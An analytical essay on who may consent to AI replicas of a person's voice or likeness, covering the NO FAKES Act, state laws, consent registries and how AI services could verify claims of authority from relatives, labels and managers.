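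When the dead person's wishes are clear, her relatives should have only a small role. They could perhaps refuse a replica she had welcomed, if it caused them real distress, but they could not approve one she had ruled out. Often her wishes are too vague to follow directly, and relatives have to supply the detail. For example, she may have said "no advertising" and left her daughter to decide whether a charity appeal counts.

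Another problem is enforcement, because relatives who ignore the dead person's wishes are the people least likely to sue over it. Williams avoided this by giving the right to an organization with its own lawyers and directors, and California's attorney general supervises charities. Someone without his resources could use a will to give a friend the power to object. A rule that nobody has standing to enforce would still influence families who want to behave well, but they aren't the families it is meant to restrain.

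### The case for letting the family decide

Relatives have a claim of their own, separate from the dead person's wishes. A film lover who dislikes the Garbo advertisement can stop watching it, but Zelda Williams has been sent replicas of her father saying things he never said. The family of Martin Luther King Jr. was in a similar position. GPS Daily's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* reports that OpenAI blocked users from making videos of him in October 2025, after his estate complained of disrespectful ones. Mourners also differ greatly from one another, so a general rule won't suit everyone. One widow may want to hear her spouse's voice again, while another may be unable to bear it.

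That supports a family's power to refuse a replica, or to keep one at home, more strongly than its power to license one to a bearings company, because a widow's grief is no particular reason for her to want her husband's replica in a commercial.

The better argument for licensing is that relatives know things about the dead that the public doesn't. The public knew Garbo as the woman who wanted to be alone, and learned only from a friend that she had never put it that way. Donaldson is confident that Garbo would be horrified, but she is relying on biographies, while Reisfield, Garbo's great-nephew, knew her in person. A relative may have heard her laugh about the old department-store films or say that she would have liked one more good part. Very little of what people tell their families is written down, so if the law accepted only written evidence, it would exclude most of the evidence.

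Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them, including *The Trial*. Brod argued that he had told Kafka he would not burn them, so Kafka would have picked someone else if he had meant it. Few readers wish Brod had obeyed. Instructions can also become outdated as circumstances change. Someone who banned all replicas in 2014 might have been thinking of clumsy concert holograms. She might have felt differently about a version of her best film dubbed into Portuguese in her own voice.

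Brod treats the choice of a proxy as evidence of what the person wanted. Garbo left everything to her niece, Gray Reisfield, who had signed the hotel register for her and presumably knew how she felt about being seen. Gray's opinion would deserve a good deal of weight. Craig is Gray's son, and Garbo's trust in Gray is weaker evidence that Garbo would have trusted his judgment about an advertisement made 36 years after her death.

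This kind of discretion can go wrong even when nobody is greedy. Relatives who miss someone may find a good replica moving, as Reisfield did, and mistake their own reaction for the dead person's. Having to write down their reasons before signing might help them catch this mistake. A page would be enough to cover what the person said and did, what offers they turned down, and how the proposed use compares. Kilmer's children could fill that page. Reisfield could fill only part of it, and writing it might have made him notice that nearly all his evidence was about films.

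The case for the family also weakens over time. Under a 70-year right like California's, a grandchild who was ten when the person died is eighty when the protection ends. For much of that time, the people in charge will have known the dead person only as children or not at all. Craig Reisfield can say he knew Garbo, but whoever makes decisions for her in 2060 will probably know her only from records.

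## What the law accepts as consent from a representative

A page of written reasons might improve a family's decision, but American law doesn't require one. The main test is whether the person who signed had the power to sign. The NO FAKES Act, the federal bill on replicas, would change who has that power. Under its current text, a living adult would generally have to sign for herself.

### Where the bill stands

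Congress has seen four versions of the NO FAKES Act since a discussion draft in 2023, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Members of both chambers introduced the latest version on May 20, 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee sent an amended text to the full Senate in June.

On September 30, Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he argued that the bill wasn't ready and might cover satire. His objection doesn't prevent an ordinary vote later, and it didn't concern who may consent on another person's behalf.

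Without a federal law, people depend on state laws. The law blog Byte Back (2026) counts eight states with statutes written specifically for AI replicas, including California, New York and Tennessee. Some of these statutes mainly protect performers or the dead.

### Who would have to sign

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a right to authorize replicas of their own voice and visual likeness. It defines a "right holder" as the person copied or anyone who has acquired the power to authorize replicas "through a license, inheritance, or otherwise". This would include a record company with a license or a nephew who inherited the right from a singer.

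A living person could not assign the right. The committee added that creditors could not take it through bankruptcy or a court order. Under that rule, the Goldmans could not have acquired the power to make a digital O. J. Simpson endorse products, though state law would still decide who could use his photograph on merchandise.

The committee made its most important change to the rules on how a living person could license the right. The May text, like the 2025 version, accepted a license signed by "the individual or an authorized representative of the individual". Rothman (2025), in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, thought this especially dangerous for the many young athletes, singers, models and actors who had already signed overreaching management agreements. A manager with such an agreement could have licensed a nineteen-year-old's voice for ten years without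 telling her, and the license would have been legally valid.

Supporters have mostly defended the bill as protection against strangers. In her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn says that AI shouldn't give "scammers and online predators" a free pass to exploit someone's voice. The amended text would also limit what a singer's own manager could sign. A license from a living adult would be valid only if "the applicable individual" had signed it, unless a union agreement governed the license. Representatives could still sign for children and for whoever holds a dead person's rights.

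On this point Rothman has largely got what she asked for. She also wanted people to have a lawyer, because they might otherwise agree to broad licenses online without noticing, but the bill doesn't require a lawyer. US law generally treats an electronic signature as equal to one in ink. A singer who clicks through an app's terms may therefore have signed personally while understanding little more than if her manager had signed for her.

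The amendment's personal signature requirement protects the nineteen-year-old from her manager, but it may also stop relatives from carrying out the wishes of someone who can no longer sign. Suppose Ines has had her stroke and her brother holds her power of attorney. She left a letter asking him to let her producer finish an album in her cloned voice. If she had died, her heirs could sign the license. While she is alive but can't understand a contract, the bill names nobody who can sign for her. A court might let a guardian do so under state law, but the committee deleted representatives for living adults and kept them elsewhere in the same clause, so a judge could easily conclude that it meant to exclude them.

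The bill doesn't mention sublicenses, so it is less clear what happens when a company that holds a license wants to pass it on. Suppose Ines licenses her replica to her label, and the label then wants to license it to an AI firm. The signature rule covers any license a right holder grants during the person's life, so on a literal reading the second license needs her signature too. The label would reply that the bill counts it as a right holder, and that her first signature already gave it the power to authorize others. One more sentence in the bill could settle the question, which matters because firms she has never heard of will usually get their permission from her label.

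Even if the license were invalid, the AI firm would be liable only if it knew that the right holder had not authorized the replica, or deliberately avoided finding out. Separate rules apply to online platforms. If the label convinced the firm that Ines had signed when she hadn't, she might have no claim against the firm under the bill until she told it otherwise.

### What one signature can cover

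The license would also have to include a "reasonably specific description" of how the company intends to use the replica. Rothman thinks neither "in audio-visual works" nor promotions for a particular brand of soda should count as specific enough. If courts accepted such descriptions, a person could find her replica in pornography under a license that never mentioned it. The bill's exceptions for news, satire and the like don't cover sexually explicit replicas, but the bill doesn't require a license to mention sexually explicit uses separately, the way the performers' union does for commercials.

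A vague description would also be risky for the company, because a court could hold the license invalid. A careful lawyer might therefore specify the product, the kind of song and the subjects to avoid. But most licenses never reach a court, and a singer who doesn't know her license is invalid will treat it as binding.

The ten-year limit is firmer. If Ines signed at twenty-two, the company would need a new signature at thirty-two, when she would probably know more about the business and have more bargaining power. The bill would give her no right to withdraw before then. If she came to hate the replica in the second year, she could rely only on whatever cancellation right her lawyer had put in the contract.

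After the license ended in the tenth year, the company could continue to use replicas it had already made, in ways the license allowed. If it had released 500 songs a year in her synthetic voice, it would have to stop making new ones but could go on selling the existing 5,000. The U.S. Copyright Office had recommended much the same arrangement. One sensible reason for it is that nobody would finance a film that had to disappear after ten years. Rothman objects that the arrangement makes the limit less meaningful than it looks. Her objection is stronger for cheap songs than for films, because a company that expects to lose the license can generate as many songs as it likes in its last month. A cap on the number of recordings would prevent that, but the bill leaves any cap to the contract.

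Some things would not require Ines's signature. The bill covers making replicas, or services designed to produce them, available to the public, so a company could build a replica of her and keep it on its own computers without her permission. It also doesn't require her permission for general AI training. Its definition of a replica excludes remixing, sampling and remastering that the copyright holder has authorized. That exclusion is reasonable for a new mix of an old album, but AI music services now offer "remixes" that may include words or melodies the singer never sang, and a label will have an incentive to apply the term as broadly as it can.

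The bill would do little about old contracts. When a license or contract covers a company's conduct, the company can be liable only if the parties signed that agreement after the bill became law. A singer who signed away all rights in 1995 would therefore get no new claim against a company acting within that contract. The sponsors may have left such singers out because changing existing contracts can lead to lawsuits.

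### Children and union members

A license for someone under eighteen could last at most five years and would end when the child turned eighteen. A representative could sign it without the child's agreement, but a court would have to approve it under state law.

These rules would have protected Brooke Shields somewhat better. If her mother had licensed a replica in 1975 instead of photographs, a judge would have had to approve the license, and "for any purpose whatsoever" would surely not have counted as a specific description of its uses. The license would have expired by 1980. But if a judge had approved a narrower license, the photographer could have kept publishing the pictures he had already generated, within its terms, even after she turned eighteen. Shields sued over existing pictures. The clause on continued use makes no exception for children, although a ten-year-old can hardly judge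 what she may regret at twenty.

Neither set of limits would apply to a license governed by a union agreement that "addresses digital replicas". The agreement's own terms would replace the ten-year limit, the personal signature, the description of uses and, for children, court approval. This might often be an improvement for members of the American performers' union, because its contracts already require specific consent and payment. But the bill sets no minimum terms for such an agreement. A weak union could accept a clause that let producers reuse replicas indefinitely, and the license would still be exempt from the limits.

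The exception also doesn't help performers outside a union. Rothman mentions union members who are bound by agreements they signed before joining, or who work for companies without a union contract. These performers would depend on the bill's own limits, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the bill, considers too weak to protect performers who license their likeness to a studio or label, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

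### A record company's right to sue

A record company could sue over an unauthorized replica of a singer like Ines even if only she could authorize one. It would need either a contract for her exclusive services as a recording artist or an exclusive license to distribute at least one of her recordings. Tennessee's 2024 statute on voices and likenesses has a similar provision.

But a label that dropped her ten years ago could still qualify if it held an exclusive license to distribute one old album. The bill wouldn't require the label to consult her before suing or to share what it won. If an AI company released 40 fake Ines songs, the label could claim $1 million, based on the minimum of $25,000 per song for a company that isn't an online service. Her share would depend on her contract.

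Their interests could also conflict over a replica she likes. Under the bill, the label could sue a fan over a replica she enjoyed but never formally authorized, though it would have no claim if she had authorized it. A label that demanded a replica's removal while knowing that she had authorized it, or without considering in good faith whether she had, would risk a penalty of at least 25,000 dollars. That gives the label some reason to ask her first.

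### Seventy years in five-year steps

Under the bill, the right would pass to a person's heirs after death like other property, and they could sell it outright. The ten-year limit on licenses would no longer apply. Whoever held the right, or that holder's representative, could sign a license without having to consider what the dead person wanted, so an estate's manager could license a replica without telling the heirs.

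The right would last for ten years after death, whatever the holder did with it. To extend it, the holder would have to show "active and authorized public use" of the voice or likeness during the last two years of that period and file a notice with the Copyright Office. Each renewal would last five years, and the holder could keep renewing on the same conditions until 70 years after death.

Under this rule in the May text, a daughter who refused every use of her mother's voice would have lost the federal right after ten years, but could have kept it for seventy if she had licensed every use. Rothman objected to the 2025 version because she thought this would sometimes force families to commercialize the dead against everyone's wishes.

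The committee partly addressed the objection. Under the amended text, selling a recording or film in which the person is readily identifiable counts as active use, even if the seller isn't the family. Robin Williams's trust, for example, bars anyone from exploiting his likeness until 2039, so the Windfall Foundation might have been unable to renew the right without breaking the terms on which it received it. With the amendment, it could cite the films that studios still sell, file the notice and keep refusing replicas.

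People who left nothing on sale would get no such help. A schoolteacher, or a stage actor whose work nobody filmed, would be protected for ten years, and the family would then have to arrange some authorized public use to extend the protection. Offering a home video for a few dollars might be enough, but that is an odd thing to ask of a family that wants to be left alone. Rothman wants the same term for everyone, and it is hard to see why a film star's family should be able to refuse replicas for sixty years longer than a teacher's.

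The paperwork also favors companies. A firm that owns the names of thirty dead celebrities has staff to track renewal deadlines, while a family may not know the deadlines exist. Even if heirs had a 95 percent chance of filing each renewal on time, their chance of filing all twelve on time would be only about 54 percent (0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.54).

Estate tax is another pressure on heirs to license replicas. Because the right is property that survives death, Rothman expects the tax authorities to count it as part of the estate. At the top federal rate of 40 percent, a right valued at $5 million would add $2 million to the tax on an estate already above the exemption. Heirs who never meant to permit a replica might have to license one to pay the tax on the right. Rothman proposed excluding the right from estate tax, but the amended text doesn't do so.

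The bill would also cover people who died long ago. If someone had been dead for at least ten years when it became law, the rights holder would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect and show authorized use in the two years before it passed. Garbo's relatives could probably qualify through her films and keep the right until 2060. Marilyn Monroe's estate inherited no right of publicity, but the bill gives the new right to a dead person's "executors, heirs, assignees, or devisees", so Authentic Brands Group might acquire control of her replicas until 2032.

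### Vague clauses in California and New York

California and New York already regulate contracts that let an employer replace a performer with her replica. California's law, known as AB 2602, and New York's similar statute both took effect on January 1, 2025. Each makes a replica clause in a contract for personal or professional services unenforceable if three conditions are all met:

- The clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
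- It doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the statute requires.

The clause is unenforceable only if all three conditions hold. A performer without a lawyer can therefore sign away a great deal if the contract describes it clearly, and a performer with a lawyer can be bound by a vague clause. In California, the lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights for her, and she must have signed or initialed a document that states the commercial terms clearly. A vague clause can also be enforceable if a union agreement expressly covers replicas.

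A good negotiator will often get either a specific description or something worth having in its place, as the states seem to assume. But a lawyer may be hired for a single afternoon by a client who will lose the part if she argues, and the statutes don't require the advice to have helped. A lawyer's presence is better evidence that the client knew what she was signing than that she would approve of a particular use five years later.

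The first condition is easy to overlook, but because of it these laws protect jobs more reliably than they protect control over one's voice. It fits an actor whose replica shoots the scenes she would have shot, but it fits less well when Ines's replica sings 10,000 customers' songs a day, because nobody would have hired her to do that in person. A company could argue that the replica takes no work from her, so the clause stands, however vague it is.

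They also set no maximum term and give the performer no right to cancel. But California goes further than the federal bill on old contracts. Its rule applies to new replica performances recorded since the start of 2025, regardless of when the parties signed. The singer with the 1995 contract could invoke it against a vague clause if she had no qualifying lawyer or union when she signed and the replica replaced her own work.

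New York's separate law for fashion models is stricter, because it requires the model's own written consent even if her agency has a general power to act for her.

### Heirs in California and New York

Both states let whoever owns a dead person's rights decide. Those rights last 70 years after death in California and 40 in New York. New York's law covers only state residents who have died since May 29, 2021, so it came too late for Monroe. The law originally let the maker of a scripted film avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits, but the state strengthened its requirement for heirs' consent in December 2025.

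That timing could cause trouble if the NO FAKES Act passed. The bill would override some state claims over replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, but it would spare state laws "regarding a digital replica" that existed on January 2, 2025. Rothman had asked what would happen to an older statute that a state amended after that date. New York has since amended such a statute, and the bill still doesn't resolve the question.

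In California, people who together hold more than half of the right can consent on behalf of everyone who shares it. If six siblings inherited equal shares, four could approve a hologram that the other two knew their brother would have hated. Those two could not block it, even if one of them had been his closest confidant and could produce his letters as evidence.

A binding will, trust or contract can prevent much of this. For people who leave none, neither state has a rule like the German one that required Marlene Dietrich's daughter to follow her mother's presumed wishes.

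### Denmark and Britain

In 2025 Denmark's government proposed a rule based on consent rather than ownership. Nobody could share a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice with the public without that person's consent. The rule would protect everyone, famous or not, until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. A private person's family wouldn't have to sell anything to keep the protection, so the proposal avoids the American bill's problem with the schoolteacher. The question of who can consent for someone who has died remains, and it matters more because the protection lasts so long.

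Britain has no general right over one's personality for a representative to exercise. A famous person's closest substitute is a claim for passing off, which applies when someone misleads the public about where goods come from or who has endorsed them. The singer Rihanna won such a case against the clothing chain Topshop over a T-shirt with her photograph on it. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2015 that buyers would think she had approved the shirt, so Topshop's license from the photographer, who owned the copyright, was not enough. But she won because the public was likely to be misled, and a clearly labeled replica might mislead nobody. A session singer unknown to the public would have little basis for a claim.

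In Britain, data protection law lets a living person withdraw her consent at any time if an AI firm relies on it to process recordings of her, whoever arranged the deal. The American bill has no equivalent. But the firm may be able to rely on another legal ground, such as its legitimate interests, and the law doesn't protect the dead. A British representative who "licenses a likeness" is therefore offering a collection of smaller things, such as copyright permissions, performers' rights and a promise not to sue. The right that Equity's members have asked the government for would replace that collection, and its drafters would have to decide whether anyone but the performer could use it.

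In the table, "no set limit" means the contract sets the limit. The entries for the NO FAKES Act describe the amended bill, which is not yet law.

| Rule | Who may sign | Must the person be told? | Time limit | Power to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act, living adult | Only the person | She signs the license, but needn't hear of each use | 10 years, but existing replicas can stay in use | Only if the license gives one |
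| NO FAKES Act, child | The child or a representative, with a court's approval | No | 5 years or until age 18, but existing replicas can stay in use | Only if the license gives one |
| NO FAKES Act, union agreement on replicas | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| NO FAKES Act, dead person | The rights holder or its representative | No duty to follow her wishes | The right lasts 10 to 70 years after death | Only if the license gives one |
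| California and New York, service contracts | The person or, under ordinary agency law, her agent | Not in every case | No set limit | Only if the contract gives one |
| California, dead person | Holders of more than half of the right | No duty to follow her wishes | 70 years after death | Only if the license gives one |
| New York, dead person | Heirs or buyers of the right | No duty to follow her wishes | 40 years after death | Only if the license gives one |
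| Britain, living person | Nobody holds a general right to license | Depends on which law applies | No set limit | Yes, where the firm relies on her consent to use her data |

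## How AI services should check and limit proxy consent

The law leaves many of these decisions to contracts, so an AI service has to decide what to ask for when a company or a relative offers it someone's voice. Several services and one public registry now have procedures for this, which work fairly well when people consent for themselves but are much less developed for those who claim to consent on someone else's behalf.

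### The Human Consent Standard

The broadest attempt comes from RSL Media, a nonprofit that the actor Cate Blanchett founded with three partners. On May 12, 2026, it launched the Human Consent Standard, a common format for people to declare whether AI systems may use their identity or their work. RSL Media (2026) listed George Clooney, Meryl Streep and the talent agency CAA among its supporters. A free registry opened on June 23. The organization has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation. It explains in *Protect Human Creativity* that it dropped the old name because it referred to licensing, which the organization doesn't do.

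Suppose Ines wants to register. According to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*, the registry is open to people in the United States and the European Union. Its form asks for her name, her profession and something that identifies her, such as a website or social media account. She verifies her identity, chooses a permission level and receives a Human Consent ID. The green level lets AI systems use her name, image, voice and movement, red prohibits it, and yellow permits it on her terms. Ines would choose yellow because she would like a Spanish version of her album but no car advertisements.

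The registry turns her choice into a signal software can read. The Verge Today's *Rsl media human consent standard* (2026) reports that AI systems can discover the standard through a website's robots.txt file, which tells automated programs what they may collect, and then check the registry. Her choice covers her voice wherever it appears, including on websites she doesn't control. According to the draft quoted in *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes*, if she has set terms, the software may need to contact a license server, which handles permission requests.

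Representatives can use the registry too. RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026) says that people with an agent, guild or manager can route requests "through an approved pathway", but it doesn't explain what an agent has to prove. Checking that a woman is Ines's manager doesn't establish that Ines lets her approve replicas.

Two entries can conflict, for example if Ines chooses red and an investment fund that has bought her record company declares her voice available. RSL Media told artists, in what appears to be an early version of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that Universal can license the recordings it owns but not their voices or their consent. That would put Ines's choice first, but it overstates the law, because some record contracts do grant such rights. The law firm Venable noted in *A New Framework for AI Permissions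 in Entertainment* (2026) that it was still unspecified how the registry would handle jointly owned works, works made for hire and characters that a studio owns. Two parties are most likely to give different answers in those cases.

Nobody has to consult the registry, but it could matter in court if the NO FAKES Act passed, since the bill makes an AI firm's liability depend on what it knew. Venable suggests that ignoring a declared permission might count as evidence that a firm knowingly disregarded someone's rights. A firm that took the fund's word for Ines's consent would find it harder to explain why it never looked her up. Newman (2026) says in *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU* that the registry would also produce timestamped records that regulators and rights holders could use as evidence.

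Venable also warns that a company could make broad AI permissions a condition of work. A studio could tell an actor to turn her entry green before it hires her, and the registry would record her choice but not the reason for it. The firm advises talent representatives to include contract clauses that allow and require them to keep their clients' entries accurate. This is sensible for a busy actor, but an AI service would then be checking her manager against a record the manager wrote. The registry could reduce this danger by notifying the actor whenever someone changed her entry.

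Most people will never register. The early questions page warned creators that AI can copy their work "unless you tell it not to". This is a fair description of the software, but a service that adopted it as a rule would treat everyone who hadn't heard of the registry as willing to be copied.

### Services that check the person

Some platforms avoid having to decide who may consent for someone by requiring that person to take part. Binker Cosen describes companies that make users enter a one-time code or record themselves reading an acknowledgment aloud. The avatar company Synthesia requires a live recording by the same person who appears in the footage. Ines's record company has her old sessions but can't produce Ines, so it would fail a check like this. But it could use those sessions to build a clone that reads the acknowledgment for her. The platform therefore has to choose a sentence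 nobody could have prepared and make sure a live person is speaking.

The voice company ElevenLabs has used a similar test for its most accurate clones, requiring the customer to read a prompt in the voice she wants to copy. For famous voices, it relies on permission from whoever controls them. In November 2025 it opened a marketplace where businesses can apply to license the voices of living performers such as Michael Caine and dead ones such as Judy Garland. ElevenLabs passes each application to the performer or the rights holder, who can refuse a particular use. This is better than a blanket license, but when the performer is dead, the service depends on the rights holder to care about what she wanted.

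YouTube's likeness detection, which opened to creators in October 2025, looks for replicas after somebody has made them. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of her face, the software looks for that face in other people's uploads, and she can ask YouTube to remove what she finds. YouTube's privacy process normally requires the complaint to come from the person depicted, with exceptions such as children and the dead. The system can find replicas made by people who would never ask permission or consult a registry. But it can't stop anyone from making a replica, and a face scan won't find a cloned voice in a song.

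### The King estate and Sora

When Sora 2 came out on September 30, 2025, OpenAI's Sora video app let users depict dead celebrities without anyone's permission, but a living person had to record herself before others could put her in videos, and she decided who had access. The app had a million downloads in less than five days. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) reports that users made Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams and Stephen Hawking appear to say disrespectful and sometimes racist things.

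Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice called the depictions of her father "demeaning, disjointed", according to Fortune (2025). King, Inc., the company that manages his legacy, asked OpenAI to act, and on October 16 the two announced that Sora would pause depictions of him. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Sora MLK Videos* reports that OpenAI had also talked to Bernice King. According to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*, the wording implied that OpenAI might allow the depictions again once it had strengthened its safeguards.

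The joint statement extended the offer to others. It said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control", but it let "authorized representatives or estate owners" ask for exclusion. King's estate and his daughter wanted the same thing. Marilyn Monroe's estate, however, is owned by a brand company, and a relative who hated a video the company liked would have had no obvious way to object.

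OpenAI could be fairly relaxed about checking who was asking, because an estate could only ask for a block. An impostor who gets a dead man blocked deprives users of some videos until somebody corrects the mistake, whereas an impostor who could authorize replicas might make him appear to endorse anything. But blocks can also restrict legitimate speech. OpenAI pointed to free speech interests in depicting historical figures, and an estate that could forbid every depiction might stop a filmmaker from criticizing the man it represents. It makes sense to accept refusals on light evidence if they cover only realistic replicas and someone can appeal.

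A right to object doesn't help people who have already objected elsewhere. Robin Williams used his trust to ban the exploitation of his likeness years before Sora existed, but users generated replicas of him anyway. The title of *Forgiveness Before Permission* criticizes this practice of generating replicas before getting permission. OpenAI could have contacted the estates of a few hundred famous people before it released Sora, though it could hardly have traced the family of everyone whose name a user might type. For everyone else, a safer rule would have been to generate no realistic replica of a recently dead person until someone with authority had agreed.

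In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shutting down the Sora app. Other video services still have to choose a default rule for replicas of dead people, and they now know how quickly users will test it.

### Four levels of authority

An AI service could treat claims of authority more consistently if it graded them by how well they show that the represented person agreed:

| Level | What the service has | What it should allow |
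|---|---|---|
| 1. Specific personal consent | The person's own agreement to a described use | That use |
| 2. Chosen representative within stated limits | Her appointment of the representative, and her written limits | Uses inside the limits, with notice to her |
| 3. Heir with evidence of wishes | Proof of inheritance, and what the dead person said or did | A named project that the evidence supports |
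| 4. Contractual holder with no evidence of agreement | Documents showing who owns the right | Nothing until someone supplies better evidence |

The grades apply to individual requests, not to the organizations making them. A record company's request is at the fourth level if it includes only a contract from 1995, but at the first if it also includes Ines's signed approval of the planned advertisement. An heir's request is also at the fourth level if she can show only a birth certificate, regardless of how close she was to her mother.

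A service can misjudge a request if it applies this order too rigidly. As far as anyone has reported, Val Kilmer's children had no appointment like the one at the second level, but they had evidence about this film and this part, which is better than a vague letter telling an agent to "handle AI matters". So a service should compare the evidence with the request before it considers the requester's title. The order doesn't fit parents well either, because a small child may have no settled wishes. A service could accept a short, narrow license from a parent, stop if the child objects, and ask her again when she grows up.

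Software for the second level already exists in health care. HL7 International's draft guide *Scalable Consent Management* describes a patient who signs a form naming a delegate, who can then sign consents for him. Ines could name a delegate in a registry the same way and add her limits. Fairpicture's *When can a person sign on behalf of others?*, written for a tool that records consent to photographs, requires a record of the signer's relationship to the person. It also leaves the signer to explain the terms to the people she represents. That may be fine for a village leader and a charity's photographer, but Ines's record company has a reason to explain as little as possible, so an AI service should contact Ines itself.

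### Asking first, and waiting for the answer

Accepting title alone is quick and gives buyers of catalogs certainty, but title says almost nothing about whether the singer agreed.

Requiring Ines's agreement as well may cost less than it seems. Suppose a lawyer charges 900 for the three hours needed to trace the contracts behind a voice license, at 300 an hour. Messaging Ines costs almost nothing once the service has her address. For an advertisement worth 60,000, the service can afford to do both. For small uses, checking with the person copied is often the only check it can afford. A birthday greeting priced at 20 doesn't cover the lawyer's fee, but the service can read Ines's instructions in a registry in less than a second.

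Requiring only notice is less demanding for the rights holder. The service tells Ines what the company wants, waits perhaps two weeks, and goes ahead unless she objects. That would have alerted the singer in the opening example before a fan did. If an advertiser has a good reason to keep a campaign secret, the service can describe the product without naming the brand and ask her to keep the request confidential. But she might be on tour, or the message might go to an address the record company supplied ten years ago, so the service shouldn't treat silence as consent. Notice without a reply is useful mainly when she has chosen the representative who consents for her, because that representative's authority doesn't depend on her answer.

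If the singer objects, her refusal should normally override a license that someone else signed. An AI service is free to turn down business, so it can respect her refusal without deciding whether the contract was valid. She and the record company can settle that in court. Defenders of title would point out that a buyer will pay less for rights a singer can block. But the buyer keeps the recordings, the royalties and any claim against her for breach of contract. It loses only this AI service's help in making a replica of her sing.

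The rule needs an exception for consent she personally gave. If an actor approved her replica for one film and changed her mind a week before the premiere, her decision would harm the producer and everyone else who worked on the film. A service could let her stop new material at any time but allow the producer to release finished scenes she had specifically approved. When she has made several statements, the latest should count unless an earlier one was a specific promise. A draft format for consent records at the IETF, which develops internet standards, handles revocation in roughly this way, with a later statement replacing an earlier one.

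When the person copied is dead, the service could ask the family for the page of written reasons suggested earlier. A relative in debt could invent a conversation with the dead person, but he would have to sign the account, and other relatives might read it. Staff at an AI company are poor judges of what Greta Garbo would have wanted, but they can notice when an application for an advertisement for bearings contains evidence only about films.

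Relatives may also give different answers. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Issues Paper 31* reports one comment that family members often disagree about the dead. If a close relative objects with evidence, the service should wait until the family settles the matter. An estranged son could use this rule to delay a project out of spite, so the service should ask him for the same page of reasons.

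### What a representative should not approve

A service can learn very little about what Ines had in mind from permission for "AI uses." A representative should have to name the product, the kind of performance and the audience, and the service should refuse any other use. Producers who complain that creative work changes as they go along can describe a range, such as songs for one film in any of three languages, and ask again if they want to go outside it.

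A narrow description helps only if the service can enforce it. Binker Cosen points out that platforms mostly use automated checks on prompts and outputs, and that users learn to rephrase. These checks let some forbidden uses through and block some legitimate ones. Suppose customers generate 10,000 songs a day in Ines's voice, 200 of them political, and a filter catches 95 percent of those. Ten get through each day, or 3,650 a year, so a representative could not keep a promise to her that there would be no political songs. If the service instead offered a fixed list of lyrics, almost none would get through, but customers would enjoy the service less.

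A description from the representative isn't enough for some uses, most clearly sexual replicas. People have strong, private feelings about these replicas that their relatives are unlikely to know, and no later payment undoes the humiliation of a wrong guess. A service should accept only the person's own specific consent and refuse to make sexual replicas of dead people who left none, since very little of value would be lost.

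Political uses are harder to judge. A widow might want her husband's voice in a campaign for the hospital he spent his life defending, and she might be right that he would have loved it. But political causes change after people die, and a familiar voice may persuade voters who don't know he never said the words. Not every such use is a lie, but an AI service can reasonably require that the husband himself approved both the cause and the use of a replica.

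Endorsements cause the most disagreement because they are a large part of what the owners of dead celebrities' rights have to sell. A ban on proxy consent would cost some families money that the dead person would have wanted them to have. A representative chosen by the person copied could reasonably approve an endorsement if the person's instructions cover that kind of product. An heir would need evidence of the person's views on advertising in particular, and a company with only a contract would have to ask the person copied.

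### When permission ends

When consent expires, somebody has to ask for it again. The bill before Congress would cap the length of many licenses, but a service can set shorter terms, such as one year for a representative's approval and a single project for an heir's. Short terms create paperwork, but a service can avoid most of it by following the bill and applying the expiry date only to new performances.

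Revocation is harder to carry out than expiry because a replica can consist of several things. The service may hold Ines's recordings, a file that represents her voice, songs it has already generated, and a general model that learned a little from her. Deleting the first two is straightforward. Removing her influence from the general model may require retraining it, which would be far too expensive to do every time one singer changed her mind. A service could leave her out of the next version instead. It would be better not to train the general model on recordings a proxy supplied unless she had separately agreed to it, because then the model would have no influence from them to remove.

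Deleting Ines's voice file also doesn't prevent new copies of her voice. A system that can copy a voice from a short clip can copy hers again as soon as another customer uploads one. To recognize and block that clip, the service has to keep some record of what she sounds like, so it can't delete everything. She should be able to choose between complete deletion and a block, and the service should use the record only for blocking.

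Even if Ines sued, she might not learn whether any of this had happened. Binker Cosen notes that a user would typically have to get past an early motion to dismiss before she could see the company's internal systems. An outside auditor could test whether the service still produces her voice, but would find it much harder to show that a general model had learned nothing from her.

A record of who consented would make other mistakes easier to find. ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies* (2023) sets out a structure for consent records that people can receive and organizations can exchange. For a replica, the record should state who signed, what gave them authority and how the fee was divided. Companies will object that fees are confidential, and a sick singer may not want the public to know that her brother decides for her. The service could give the full record to the person copied or her chosen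 representative and publish only the signer's role. Listeners would see that a record company had approved the replica, while Ines could also see that the company had kept three-quarters of the fee.

### A singer's voice in an advertisement

Suppose the fund that bought Ines's record company asks an AI service for a 30-second car advertisement in her voice. The car maker will pay 60,000, of which the fund keeps 45,000 and Ines gets 15,000.

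The service first confirms that the voice on the files is hers, not a backing singer's. It then checks her contract, which doesn't cover car advertisements, so the request fails under all three views.

To see where the views differ, suppose instead that she had signed a contract that clearly gave the company the right to license replicas of her voice for advertising:

| What the service learns next | Rights holder's permission is enough | Only Ines can consent | A bound representative may consent |
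|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has asked her | Pass | Stop | Stop |
| Her manager approves under her written instructions, which allow car advertisements | Pass | Stop until she approves this one | Pass |
| She doesn't reply | Pass | Stop | Stop |
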